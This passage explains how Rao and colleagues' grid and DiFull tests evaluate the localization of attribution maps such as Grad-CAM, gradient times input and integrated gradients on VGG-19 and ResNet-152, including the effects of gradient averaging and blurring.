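A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. Because the score uses the entire map, a single peak that falls in the right place by chance isn't enough for a high score, and a bright centre doesn't help either.

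Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. At the pixels, gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost as likely to place positive values outside the correct photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did no better, and on VGG-19 its median score was below that of a uniform map. At the final layer, all three methods localized well and about equally. Localization improved with depth in all seven networks, steadily for gradient times input but only near the final layer for Grad-CAM.

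Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage over gradient times input in localization therefore comes from explaining a later layer. But the result doesn't show that averaging gradients is harmless, because ResNet-152 averages each channel after the final layer, so Grad-CAM and gradient times input have to agree at that layer.

VGG-19 provides a real comparison, but the grid weakens it. The picture is twice as wide and high as usual, so Rao and colleagues slide the classifier head over it and average the scores from 64 overlapping positions. A cell near the middle gets gradients from up to 49 of these positions, which evens out some of the head's position-specific weights before Grad-CAM averages the gradients.

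A faithful map can get a low score in this test. If the grid contains two kinds of dog, features of one may raise the model's score for the other, and the map should then highlight both.

### Disconnecting the pictures

Rao and colleagues solved this problem with a second test, DiFull, in which each photograph has its own classifier head. The network processes the photographs separately, so the score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three. Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. As in the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, anything a map highlights outside the region connected to the score is a mistake.

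For example, suppose a dog channel has a total activation of 10 in each of those two photographs. The gradient of the top-left score is 0.4 throughout the top-left photograph and 0 in the other three. Gradient times input gives 4 to the top-left dog and 0 to the other, for a localization score of 1. The mean gradient over the whole grid is 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives 1 to each dog, for a localization score of 0.5.

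The experiment had the same outcome. At the final layer, gradient times input and LayerCAM localized almost perfectly, while Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. The other methods with one weight per channel also highlighted both, including Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, which don't use gradients. A less artificial version, in which neighbouring photographs could influence each other slightly near their borders, gave similar results.

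With ResNet-152, this comes very close to isolating the averaging step. All the gradients in a channel are equal inside the connected photograph and zero outside it, so Grad-CAM's weights differ from those of gradient times input only because Grad-CAM averages over the grid. The final ReLU makes no difference because the localization score ignores negative values. But the outcome follows from the design, so we can't use it to estimate how large the error is in an ordinary network.

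Rao and colleagues stress that DiFull is also only a minimum requirement, because it can't check whether the map is right inside the connected photograph. A method can also pass it for the wrong reasons. Layer-wise relevance propagation with a rule that follows only positive contributions did very well until they added a layer in which extra contributions from the disconnected photographs cancelled out exactly. The network's output stayed the same for every input, but nearly all the attribution moved to photographs that couldn't affect the output.

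The effect of averaging on deletion and insertion results in an unmodified network remains untested. The direct experiment would compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer of a network such as VGG-16, whose head has different weights at different positions. Neither Møller and colleagues nor Domeniconi and colleagues made this comparison.

### Averaging after multiplying

Rao and colleagues also tried averaging at a different point in the calculation. They computed gradient times input and integrated gradients at the pixels, then blurred the maps, which gave each pixel a weighted average of the products around it.

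This can work partly because the localization score counts only positive values. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in the correct photograph have products of 5, −3, 4 and −2, and four in a wrong one have −4, 3, −5 and 2. The positive values add up to 9 and 5, for a score of 9/14 ≈ 0.64. Averaging each group lets values of opposite sign cancel, which gives 1 and −1 and raises the score to 1, even though each group's total is unchanged.

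On VGG-19, blurring improved both methods greatly. Integrated gradients at the pixels, blurred with a window 257 pixels wide, localized better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Rao and colleagues also checked whether each method did well on the same pictures as Grad-CAM. Blurring with a 129-pixel window raised the rank correlation between the localization scores of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78. For gradient times input, blurring raised the correlation with Grad-CAM from 0.20 to at most 0.44.

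The improvement depended on the network. On ResNet-152, the correlation for gradient times input rose from 0.10 to at most 0.18, and blurring its maps didn't reliably improve localisation. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which moves much of the evidence into the biases that gradient times input leaves out. When they used a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, blurring gradient times input no longer helped.

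Blurring leaks some attribution across the borders in DiFull, but only as far as the window reaches. It spreads contributions already computed from each pixel's own gradient. Grad-CAM averages the gradients before computing contributions, so a photograph at any distance can receive attribution just because it contains the same features.
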